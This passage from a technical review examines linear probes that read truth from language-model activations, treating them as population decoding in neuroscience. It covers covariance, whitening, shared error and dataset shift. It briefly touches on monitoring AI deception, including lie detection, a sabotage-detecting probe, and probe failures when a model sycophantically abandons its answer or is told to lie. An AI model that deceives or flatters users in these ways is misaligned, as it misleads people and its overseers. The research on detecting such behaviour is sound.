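where I is the identity matrix. The penalty adds λ to every estimated variance. With 5,000 examples in the earlier table, the largest estimated variance is about 400 times the smallest. Adding 1 to both reduces the ratio to less than 5. Logistic regression has no formula this simple, but the penalty also discourages it from relying on quiet directions, because using a small fluctuation takes a large weight.

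This explains why whitening reduced the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790 even though Lee and colleagues kept the penalty. Whitening scales up the directions with the lowest estimated variance until they vary as much as the rest, so a probe can use them without large weights. In the least-squares version, the penalised weights in the whitened space are proportional to Σ̂^(−1/2)δ for any λ. In the original coordinates, they are proportional to Σ̂⁻¹δ, the weights of LDA without shrinkage. Whitening would be ideal if Σ were known, but with an estimated Σ it removes the protection that the penalty provides.

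Logistic regression reached 0.928 on these small datasets even without a penalty. When two classes are separable, it tends towards the boundary with the widest gap between them, which corresponds to the shortest weight vector that keeps every example on the correct side by a fixed margin. This tendency towards small weights probably kept it from relying too heavily on directions in which the activations vary little.

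Another remedy is to project the activations onto a few directions and estimate the covariance only within them. With five directions, the covariance has 15 entries to estimate instead of 8.4 million. The choice of directions matters. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.795 from the five directions with the most variance, but 0.926 from five chosen by partial least squares, which uses the labels. With 200 or fewer labelled examples, a probe using three directions chosen by partial least squares beat logistic regression on all the coordinates, but with 500 or more it did worse.

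*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that modelling the covariance helps. The study covered 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and used partial least squares to reduce the activations to between two and eight dimensions. Within that space, a classifier that chose the closer of the two class averages came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained linear probe. Methods that modelled the covariance did no better. Adding dimensions reduced performance, and for GPT-2 the AUROC fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

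But partial least squares itself uses the covariance. Its first direction is δ, and its second is a mixture of δ and Σδ, chosen so that the two scores are uncorrelated. The projection therefore partly corrects for the covariance, as multiplying by Σ⁻¹ would, before the classifier compares any distances. Cho and colleagues found that the projection raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.081 over a difference-of-means probe on the original activations. Some of that improvement probably comes from using the covariance.

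### What neuroscientists do with too few trials

Neuroscientists with fewer trials than neurons have the same problem, but many of them want to know how much information a population contains, not to build a working decoder. They can therefore correct the final number without finding good weights. The correction that Kanitscheider and colleagues derived for Gaussian noise is

d′² ≈ δ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹δ̂ × (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/T,

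where δ̂ is the estimated mean difference, N is the number of neurons and T is the number of trials per stimulus.

Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 coordinates and there are 5,000 examples of each class, with a true squared d′ of 5.5. On average, the uncorrected formula would give about 12.1 and the corrected formula would give 5.5. LDA would reach only 2.5 on new examples, so a researcher would learn from the corrected estimate that a much better linear probe exists, though not what its weights are. The correction only works if T, the number of examples of each class, is greater than (N + 2)/2, where N is the number of coordinates. Here that means at least 2,050 examples of each class.

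Kafashan and colleagues had enough trials for this correction, while Rumyantsev and colleagues first had to reduce the dimensions with partial least squares. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity* also used partial least squares, to visualise recordings from the hippocampus, and noted that the method suits data with more neurons than trials.

*Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy* (Heller and David, 2022) proposes a simpler projection onto only two directions, δ and the largest noise mode. A few trials can be enough to estimate a large mode even when they are far too few to estimate individual correlations. In simulations with 100 neurons, the covariance between two neurons was 0.04, but even with more than 100 trials a typical estimate was wrong by about 0.14. When the variance of the noise modes fell off in proportion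 to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, about 50 trials were enough to estimate the largest mode's direction quite accurately, with a cosine of about 0.9 between the estimated and true directions.

A test of the method used 52 units in a ferret's auditory cortex, with 50 repeats of each sound. The two directions together worked better than δ alone for detecting a faint tone in noise, but the second direction made almost no difference for distinguishing noises about an octave apart in frequency.

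The largest noise mode was partly aligned with δ in the tone task but not in the frequency task. The second direction helps only when the mode is partly aligned with δ. If the mode is perpendicular to δ, fluctuations along it are uncorrelated with those along δ, so a decoder can't use one to predict the other. If the mode points exactly along δ, it provides no separate measurement to subtract.

Lee and colleagues' probe, which uses δ and four other directions, is broadly similar. Its AUROC was about halfway between those of δ alone and regularised logistic regression. Matching logistic regression required more directions, and with them some form of shrinkage or penalty.

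### How far the parallel with cortex goes

In mouse V1, the largest noise mode was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the responses to two gratings. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* reports much the same for a trained model of V1. In language models, Lee and colleagues found that more than 97% of the variance they measured was outside the direction of δ. In both cases, most of the variation barely affects a readout along δ.

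But this doesn't show how much a readout gains from modelling the covariance. The gain depends on how the signal is divided among the noise modes. Let cᵢ be the share of δ's squared length along mode i, and λᵢ the variance of that mode. The best linear readout has a squared d′ that is

(Σᵢ cᵢλᵢ) × (Σᵢ cᵢ/λᵢ)

times that of a readout with δ as its weights. Here Σᵢ means a sum over the modes. If δ lies along a single mode, the result is 1, even if the mode contains only a tiny share of the total variance. If δ is spread over quiet and noisy modes, the result can be much larger. For the invented pair of neurons with δ = (4, 2), it is 4.1 × 0.4, or 1.64.

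This ratio was apparently close to 1 in the V1 recordings of Rumyantsev and colleagues, where δ lay mainly along one of the smaller modes. It is about 2.9 for Lee and colleagues' models, so the models' δ must be spread over directions with quite different variances. In this respect the models are more like the recordings of Stringer and colleagues, where using the correlations halved the decoding error.

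δ could also be one of the noisier directions in the residual stream, even with only 3% of the variance. With 4,096 coordinates, the average direction has about 0.02% of the variance, so 3% is more than a hundred times the average.

The share also depends on the texts, so adding more topics or a second language could lower it even if the model represented truth the same way.

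## Do more coordinates, layers or probes keep improving the reading?

A probe can come close to its best score using only a small part of the residual stream. Lee and colleagues ranked one layer's coordinates with a sparse logistic regression, whose penalty sets most weights to zero, and trained new probes on the highest-ranked ones. Across their nine combinations of model and dataset, 200 of about 4,000 coordinates recovered 98.3% of the AUROC of a probe that used them all, while 100 random coordinates reached an AUROC of 0.840. Adding layers helped even less than adding coordinates. Averaging the probes from five layers gave an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer.

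The table adds the squared d′ that would produce each AUROC if the scores were normally distributed.

| Coordinates | AUROC | Equivalent squared d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.840 | 2.0 |
| 50 chosen | 0.896 | 3.2 |
| 100 chosen | 0.919 | 3.9 |
| 200 chosen | 0.933 | 4.5 |
| About 800 chosen | 0.942 | 4.9 |
| All | 0.950 | 5.4 |

The figure of 98.3% overstates how much the 200 coordinates recover, because even random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, which is 53% of 0.950. Measured by squared d′, they recover 83%.

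Adding the best coordinates first makes any curve flatten, so that curve can't show whether shared variation limits the reading. Random subsets are a fairer test. If the coordinates varied independently within each class, squared d′ would grow in proportion to their number, and a value of 2.0 for 100 random coordinates would imply 70 to 80 for the whole layer. The actual value for the whole layer was 5.4. Either the coordinates share a lot of variation, or the probe can't find good weights for thousands of coordinates from a few thousand examples.

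### When more neurons make a probe worse

Probes on MLP neurons show that poor weights are at least part of the reason. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, asked four models medical questions and trained probes to predict, from activations at the end of the question, whether the answer would be wrong. Selecting the neurons that best separated the two classes helped only when the probe used fewer than about 50 neurons, and random sets from the same layer had caught up by about 300. The AUROC peaked at 300 to 750 neurons and then fell. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on 500 random neurons scored 0.859, while a probe on the whole layer scored 0.815.

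Adding neurons can't remove information, so the fall must come from errors in the weights. The previous section's formula for LDA's accuracy on new examples shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every coordinate adds 0.01 to the best possible squared d′, with no ceiling, and a researcher has 2,000 training examples.

| Coordinates | Best possible squared d′ | LDA's squared d′ on new examples |
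|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1,900 | 19 | 0.8 |

The measured curve looks flat between 500 and 1,500 coordinates, although the information triples. Penalizing the weights, as Vankadaru and colleagues did, makes the curve's fall gentler but doesn't always prevent it.

More training data doesn't necessarily change the best number of neurons by much. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) made the same kind of prediction for general-knowledge questions, using nearly 10,000 training questions and neurons from every layer. On TriviaQA, their linear probes did best with 256 neurons in two models and 512 in the third. A probe on 16 chosen neurons did slightly better than a linear probe on the last layer's whole residual stream. With so few neurons, accuracy depends much more on which ones the researcher picks.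 In *H-Neurons* (2025), classifiers using very small random sets of neurons from two Gemma 3 models were right only 56% to 65% of the time.

Random sets of neurons can catch up because many neurons carry similar information. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse probe to select 22 neurons in Gemma 3 4B across three datasets. Of these, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had left out. When the training data was resampled, the probe chose partly different neurons. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found similar redundancy in two small 768-coordinate models trained on artificial tasks. Erasing up to 256 directions reduced a refitted probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

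But redundancy alone doesn't imply a ceiling, because neurons that carry the same signal can still make independent errors. Cavus and colleagues calculated their correlations across correct and incorrect answers together, so the values mix signal correlation with noise correlation.

### A flat accuracy curve can hide growing information

Accuracy and AUROC can't exceed 1, but squared d′ has no upper limit. In the next table, squared d′ doubles at each step, assuming bell-shaped scores and equal numbers of true and false statements.

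| Squared d′ | AUROC | Accuracy | Errors in 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 86.8% | 132 |
| 10 | 0.987 | 94.3% | 57 |
| 20 | 0.9992 | 98.7% | 13 |
| 40 | 1.0000 | 99.9% | 1 |

The last doubling adds as much information as all the previous rows together, but it raises accuracy by only about one percentage point. A few mislabelled statements would hide that gain.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) followed linear probes for 164 concepts through a model's training. Their median accuracy was already 0.998 at the first checkpoint after training began, so it had little room to rise, and it ended at 0.999. The probes' median margin, a measure of how far the examples lie from the decision boundary, rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8. Margin isn't measured in standard deviations, so these values can't be converted to d′, but they show changes that the accuracy figures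 don't.

Calculating d′ directly from a probe's scores on new statements is a better way to look for a ceiling than converting from AUROC. The conversion is only approximate because it assumes normal distributions, and Lee and colleagues found that activations along δ were not normally distributed in any of their nine combinations.

But doubling squared d′ from 5.4 would have visibly raised the AUROC, from 0.95 to 0.99, so AUROC's upper limit of 1 doesn't explain their own flat curves.

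### Layers, tokens and combined probes

If five layers were equally good and made independent errors, averaging their probes would multiply squared d′ by five, from 5.5 to about 28. Lee and colleagues' average reached only 5.7. Five equally good probes would improve that little if the errors of any two had a correlation of about 0.97. This fits the strong correlations between neighbouring layers that Fernando and Guitchounts measured.

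Averaging every layer gave an overall AUROC of 0.944, slightly worse than the best single layer. It raised the score on FaithDial from 0.954 to 0.958 but lowered it on TruthfulQA from 0.940 to 0.916. More elaborate combinations didn't help. Joining an early, a middle and a late layer into one vector gave only 0.870, probably because the probe had three times as many weights to estimate. An attention-based network that learned how to combine layers reached 0.928.

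Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found little benefit from using all the layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B instead of one. Three methods that used the whole sequence of layers scored between 0.015 lower and 0.019 higher in AUROC than the best single layer.

Averaging several layers can still be worthwhile because it doesn't require knowing the best layer in advance. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage, fits a separate linear probe to each of six layers between 30% and 90% of a model's depth.

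Tokens from one text are also far from independent. The earlier estimate was that 100 of them may be worth only nine independent ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) joined the activations from three token positions, a total of 10,752 numbers, and compressed them to 128 components that kept 52.7% of the variance. The paper attributes this to redundancy between the positions. But a single position might compress just as well, so the percentage doesn't show how much the other two add. Averaging over tokens can also weaken a signal, since Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a model need not represent a variable along the same direction at every position.

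Using a larger model helped more than adding coordinates, layers or probes. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues' best-layer AUROC rose from 0.865 for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to 0.979 for Llama 3.1 70B, equivalent to a rise in squared d′ from 2.4 to 8.3. Larger models may represent truth more cleanly, but they also contain more facts, and missing facts could separately limit how well truth can be read from a smaller model.

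### How mistaken beliefs could create a ceiling

The theory of information-limiting correlations suggests such a ceiling, but no one has measured one. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If its activations reflect what it has learned, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" will produce activations typical of a true statement, and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" will produce those typical of a false one. Both activations will then be in the wrong place along the truth direction. Every coordinate and layer that carries the truth signal carries the same mistake, so combining them can't remove it.

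To put this in the earlier notation, let δ_b be the difference in average activation between statements that the model treats as true and those it treats as false. Suppose it is mistaken about a proportion p of the facts, equally often for true and false statements. When we label the statements by the facts, the mistakes shrink the mean difference to

δ = (1 − 2p)δ_b,

and add p(1 − p)δ_bδ_bᵀ to the within-class covariance. Writing this in terms of δ gives

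Σ = Σ₀ + εδδᵀ, with ε = p(1 − p) / (1 − 2p)²,

where Σ₀ is the covariance from everything else. This has exactly the form of an information-limiting correlation, so squared d′ can't exceed 1/ε.

| Facts the model has wrong | Highest possible squared d′ | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.70 |

If the probe's score depends only on which side the model takes, the highest AUROC is 1 − p. The scores within each class then form two separate clusters, so converting between AUROC and squared d′ by assuming a bell curve would give the wrong answer.

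The ceiling exists only when we score the probe against the facts. If we labelled the statements by what the model believes, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would count as true and the probe would have read it correctly. A researcher checking whether a model is lying would want those labels, because a sincere mistake isn't a lie. Finding factual errors would require evidence from outside the model, such as a reference work or a second model that makes different mistakes.

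In cortex, the comparable ceiling comes from the limited information that the senses supply. *How High Is 0.6?* applies the same principle to probes, since no probe can do better than the best possible predictor given the full input. For a factual statement, the limit comes from what the model learned during training rather than from the input, because the words determine whether the statement is true.

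### Do activations follow what the model knows?

Vicidomini compared truth readings with knowledge, measured as the share of 200 factual prompts that a model completed correctly. The comparison covered 14 models, most with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and used 250 pairs of true and false statements. In the Qwen2.5 base models, the share of correct completions rose with size from 28% to 32% to 38%, and the AUROC of a full linear probe rose from 0.762 to 0.854 to 0.882. The two Llama 3.2 models showed the same pattern. Across all 14 models, however, the correlation between knowledge and AUROC was only about 0.4. For example, OLMo 2 1B completed 33% of the prompts correctly, but the probe's AUROC on it was 0.644.

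These comparisons don't separate mistakes from ignorance. A model trained on no text about a minor historical figure may not represent the person's native language, so true and false statements about it would produce similar activations. The resulting signal is weak, but if it points in the right direction, a probe can make it clearer by combining many coordinates. If the model has learned something false, the signal points in the wrong direction, and more coordinates only make the wrong answer clearer. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to look at individual facts that a model consistently gets wrong.

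One comparison counts against the simplest form of the argument. Of the TruthfulQA questions that Derogar Odolou and colleagues could label, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 38% incorrectly. If each wrong answer were a belief and the activations followed that belief, a probe's AUROC on these questions shouldn't exceed about 0.62. Lee and colleagues' probe on the same model reached 0.949 on prewritten answers to questions from that dataset.

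The model may represent a correct answer as true even if it wouldn't have produced it, or repeat a popular misconception without representing it as true. The probe could also be relying on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* found that a classifier given only the text scored 0.97 to 0.99 on some datasets of number comparisons, and the accuracy of a probe that relies on such cues isn't limited by what the model represents as true. Lee and colleagues had 4,135 answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so if answers to the same question appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe could have learned something specific to that question.

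Another premise is that a mistake affects every part of the model alike. Readings from neighbouring layers have nearly identical errors, which fits this premise, but any other variation the layers share would have the same effect. Some errors can clearly be removed. Vicidomini read truth along a single direction, both in the whole residual stream and in the attention output of the same layer. The attention output gave the better reading in all 14 models, with an AUROC of 0.895 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.776 for the whole stream. A mistaken belief common to both would have lowered both scores, so the difference must come from something else in the stream.

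### What a model's uncertainty can add

A model's activations might also encode its uncertainty. Vankadaru and colleagues predicted which answers would be wrong before the model had written them, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86, so some such signal exists. But it may reflect how hard or obscure the question is, rather than anything about the particular answer. Derogar Odolou and colleagues cite work that found directions associated with whether a model recognises the person or thing it is asked about.

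For a model's own answers, this uncertainty signal is direct evidence about truth, since uncertain answers are more often wrong. A linear probe can include it in the weighted sum. When someone else wrote the statements, half of them true, uncertainty is about equally common among the true and false ones. The signal then shows that a reading is less reliable, but not whether it errs toward true or false, so adding it to a weighted sum doesn't help.

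A nonlinear probe could use familiarity to adjust the strength of each reading. Suppose a model is mistaken about 2% of familiar facts and 30% of unfamiliar ones, with equal numbers of each. It is then wrong 16% of the time, and a probe that reads only whether the model believes a statement has an AUROC of 0.84. If the probe also gives weaker scores to statements about unfamiliar facts, the AUROC rises to 0.91. Accuracy stays at 84% if the probe must classify every statement, but rises to 98% on the remaining statements if it can skip the unfamiliar ones. Mistaken beliefs therefore limit accuracy on the full set more than they limit AUROC.

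### Splitting the residual stream in half

The split-population test that Le and Wei applied to neurons could measure how much error is shared. No published study appears to have run it on a language model, but the two-class version needs few changes. A researcher would first rotate the residual stream at random, so that the result doesn't depend on its original axes, and divide the new coordinates into two equal sets. The researcher would then train a covariance-aware probe on each set and score new statements with both. After rescaling each probe's scores so that the averages for true and false statements are 1 apart, the researcher would subtract each class's average to get the probe's error. The covariance of the two probes' errors estimates ε, and the limit on squared d′ is 1/ε.

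Suppose two probes each have an error variance of 0.30, which gives each a squared d′ of 3.3. If their errors have a covariance of 0.10, averaging their scores reduces the variance to 0.20 and raises squared d′ to 5. The estimated limit is 10, so more coordinates of the same kind would still help. If the covariance is 0.28, averaging raises squared d′ only to 3.4 and the limit is 3.6, so more coordinates would add almost nothing. A real model has a fixed width, so the limit describes a hypothetical wider model whose extra coordinates behave like the existing ones.

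A nuisance feature such as topic can look like a limit if it affects both sets. For example, a wider model could consist of many copies of the two coordinates from the earlier truth and topic example, each with its own independent variation, and the statements could be split evenly between the two topics. The best possible squared d′ would then have no ceiling, because each extra copy would add about 2 to it.

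| Copies in each half | Best squared d′ from one half | Apparent limit, covariance-aware probes | Apparent limit, difference-of-means probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 25 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,700 | 1 |
| 100 | 200 | 160,000 | 1 |

Difference-of-means probes give a limit of 1 at every size because they don't subtract the topic. Covariance-aware probes give a false limit that soon rises far above what the probes achieve. If the model were also wrong about a tenth of the facts, their estimate would settle near the true limit of 7.1.

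In practice, the weights would not be optimal. Le and Wei derive the extra covariance that arises when both halves share harmless variation, and argue that it shrinks quickly in large populations if that variation has no particular relation to the signal. In a hand-built set of statements, topic and phrasing may well be related to the signal. A researcher could check by repeating the test within a single topic.

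Wrong labels are harder to detect because they affect both probes exactly as mistaken beliefs do. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the test would give a limit of 17 even for a model that knew every fact. Too few examples can also produce a false ceiling, as with neurons. Training the two probes on different statements would at least stop them from learning the same chance patterns.

A researcher could test whether mistaken beliefs cause the shared error by running the test twice on the same statements, first with labels based on the facts and then with labels based on the model's own answers to the corresponding questions. With the second set of labels, the covariance should fall sharply if mistaken beliefs are the cause and stay about the same if the cause is topic or phrasing.

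## What happens when the correlations change between training and use?

The weights Σ⁻¹δ are the best linear weights only while new texts have the same covariance Σ and mean difference δ as the training texts. If a probe uses a correlation to cancel irrelevant variation, it can amplify that variation when the correlation changes. Truth probes often fail on new kinds of text, but a change in Σ alone can't cause some of the worst failures, in which a probe scores false statements above true ones.

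### A correlation that reverses

In the hypothetical two-coordinate model from earlier, truth moves the activation by (2, 0) and a change of topic moves it by (4, 4). When the training statements are split evenly between two topics, each coordinate has a variance of 5 and their correlation is 0.8. Because of that correlation, the best weights are proportional to (5, −4), which cancels most of the topic's effect.

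Suppose someone applies this probe to statements that share one topic but come in two styles, and changing the style moves the activation by (4, −4). Each coordinate still has a variance of 5, but the correlation is now −0.8. Changing the style moves the probe's output 3.6 times as far as changing a statement from false to true. Changing the topic moved it only 0.4 times as far. With δ as the weights, changing either the topic or the style moves the output twice as far as changing a statement from false to true.

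The table gives squared d′ for new statements with the same variances but a different correlation, as would happen if they varied in both topic and style.

| Correlation in the new statements | Best weights, refitted | Old weights, (5, −4) | δ as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| −0.8 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The old weights lose their whole advantage when the correlation falls to 0.4, long before it reverses. Marks and Tegmark avoided this risk by using δ alone on statements from other datasets. But a difference-of-means probe would also get worse if the new statements varied more along δ. The last column is constant only because the variance of the first coordinate stays the same.

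Bhandari and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on TriviaQA and applied them, without retraining, to HaluEval and to PopQA, whose questions are about obscure people and things. Each cell shows the AUROC of the difference-of-means probe, then that of LDA. The TriviaQA scores are repeated from earlier for comparison.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66, 0.77 | 0.62, 0.70 | chance, 0.56 |
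| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55, 0.66 | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.59, 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.54, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.67, 0.60 |

LDA stayed ahead in four of the six transfers, so the weights it learned on TriviaQA still had some use on other datasets. In Qwen, though, LDA fell behind on both new datasets. The PopQA scores may be somewhat unreliable, because the models often asked which person or thing the question meant, and the automatic marking counted those replies as wrong.

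### When the signal itself changes

A change in Σ alone can make a probe nearly useless, but it can't make the probe score false statements higher than true ones on average. If δ is the same as in training, the average output is still higher for true statements by δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which is always positive. Here Σ is from the training set. For bell-shaped noise, the AUROC therefore stays above 0.5, so a score well below 0.5 means that δ has changed.

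Suppose the new statements are sums, and truth moves their activations by (0, 2) instead of (2, 0). The probe's weights (5, −4) then lower its output by 8 when a sum is correct, so it ranks incorrect sums above correct ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on the original statements performs at chance on these sums.

δ can also be misleading from the start, if the training labels are confounded with another feature. Suppose 80% of the true training statements are about translations, but only 20% of the false ones are. The measured mean difference is then (4.4, 2.4), most of which comes from topic. The next table shows what happens to the two probes when topic and truth become unrelated, and when their relationship reverses. A negative d′ means that false statements score higher on average.

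| Translations among true and false statements | d′, covariance-aware probe | d′, difference-of-means probe |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20%, as in training | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Here the covariance-aware probe is more robust, because topic still varies within each class. Σ therefore contains a large variance in the topic direction, and the weights Σ⁻¹δ rely on that direction less. Modelling the covariance can protect a probe from a misleading label, but it can also make the probe more vulnerable to a changed correlation.

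Number comparisons are a real case of confounding. *How High Is 0.6?* trained a text-only classifier on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements that one number is smaller. The classifier scored 0.00, because number words that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false. For comparison, the published probes of Marks and Tegmark scored 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned much the same cue as the text classifier. When the training set included both kinds of comparison, the probes scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations in both models, and the text-only classifier scored 0.49.

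Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove confounding by balancing the labels. A conventional probe reads the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is correct, so it can use anything correct answers have in common, such as length. In their task, they add the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and the probe predicts whether that word is right. Cues like length don't help, because each answer appears equally often with both labels.

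With small neural networks as the probes, the conventional labels gave the higher AUROC on TriviaQA in two of the three models, but the balanced labels gave the higher AUROC in five of the six transfers to other datasets. In Gemma, for example, the AUROC on HaluEval was 0.74 with balanced labels and 0.65 with conventional ones. We would expect this pattern if the conventional probes had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. However, the two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, which could account for some of the difference.

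### Negated statements

Negation is the best-studied case of a truth probe that reverses. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced earlier that year. The probes were small neural networks that read one of three late layers of LLaMA 30B. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then tested them on a subject left out of training.

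On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. They were right only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and 43% to 56% of the time on negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training set.

They then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. The small gain is not very surprising, because the training set also contained about 16,000 statements from the original collections. Negated statements made up only about 3% of the total, so the affirmative ones still largely determined what the probes learned.

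Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failure with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In their account, truth contributes

τ(t_G + p t_P)

to the activation. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P is a polarity direction, along which truth has opposite effects in affirmative and negated statements. The mean difference is then 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If a difference-of-means probe learns from affirmative statements only, making a negated statement true changes its output by

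4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The probe works if the general direction is longer, reverses if the polarity direction is longer, and performs at chance if the two have equal length. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the polarity direction, t_P, from the mean difference, so it becomes variation within each class.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined these two directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means the probe ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, it generalised well to negated statements.

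At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues therefore describe the two-dimensional picture as one stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

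Depth doesn't explain every failure, however. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where the reversal should have been over if all models developed the same way. They also used nonlinear probes, an older model and more varied statements, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

### Other tasks and other prompts

Statements that require a calculation are a harder test than negation. Poulis and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate correct equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", from incorrect ones, but only in much later layers than for simple facts. A probe trained on equations with two operations reached an AUROC of less than 0.65 on equations with three.

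They also used statements about how many of the listed cities are in a certain country. With two cities, the probe behaved as it did on statements joining two facts, perhaps because the model can compare the two countries without counting. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations for longer lists therefore contained a readable signal, but along a different direction from the one that worked for short lists. The harder statements were also longer, so length may be part of the problem.

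Even a question placed before a statement can change δ. Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two sets of weights were almost perpendicular, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy in some layers when the question was present. Adding the question also changed the last token from a full stop to a colon, but a control that ended in a full stop gave consistent results.

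The same instruction improved transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements without the instruction and 1.00 with it. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly without an instruction, but reached 0.96 with one. Asking the model to judge correctness may make its representations of different kinds of truth more similar, if training and use both include the same kind of prompt.

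### Do different datasets share a truth direction?

Lee and colleagues divided TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question and calculated the mean difference, δ, in each. The cosine between the two δs averaged 0.85 across three models, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 perpendicular directions. When they compared TruthfulQA and their two conversational datasets with one another, the cosine averaged only 0.12. Random directions would give about 0.013, so the δs from different datasets are slightly aligned.

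They take this as evidence that different kinds of factual error have different directions. But formatting could also explain the result, because the two halves of TruthfulQA share a format as well as similar kinds of error, while the other datasets differ in both.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) also found that probes generally fail on new tasks, though some pairs of tasks share more than others. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple factual statements had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Training a probe on the type of text it will be used on is therefore not always better than training it on cleaner examples of truth.

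A small cosine doesn't prove that a probe will fail, because the ordinary cosine ignores the covariance. In the two-coordinate model, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet their outputs have a correlation of 0.8 when topic varies. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a cosine that takes this into account. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

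w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on those data. In Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this relationship to future work, but much of it follows from a result used earlier for animals' readouts. If w_B is the best readout of the test data and Σ is the within-class covariance, the d′ of the other probe is the best d′ multiplied by exactly this correlation. Their Σ includes the differences between the classes, and they predicted AUROC instead of d′, so the relationship is only approximate for them. Calculating the measure requires a good probe for the new dataset, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

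The datasets included five kinds of truth: facts, definitions, logical inferences, events in fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the other four. But they failed almost completely, with AUROCs around 0.55, when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

The probes also failed on a set in which the prompt asked the model to act as a dishonest person. In that set, true statements counted as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe trained on those labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. This is below chance partly because the probe was trained to classify literal falsehoods as honest.

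### Whitening against misleading cues

If a probe fails because it learned a misleading cue, whitening may help, although it made Lee and colleagues' probes much worse on texts like the training texts. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, begin with the tendency of an L2 penalty, described earlier, to steer a probe away from quiet directions. Written in whitened coordinates, the penalty is proportional to

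Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ,

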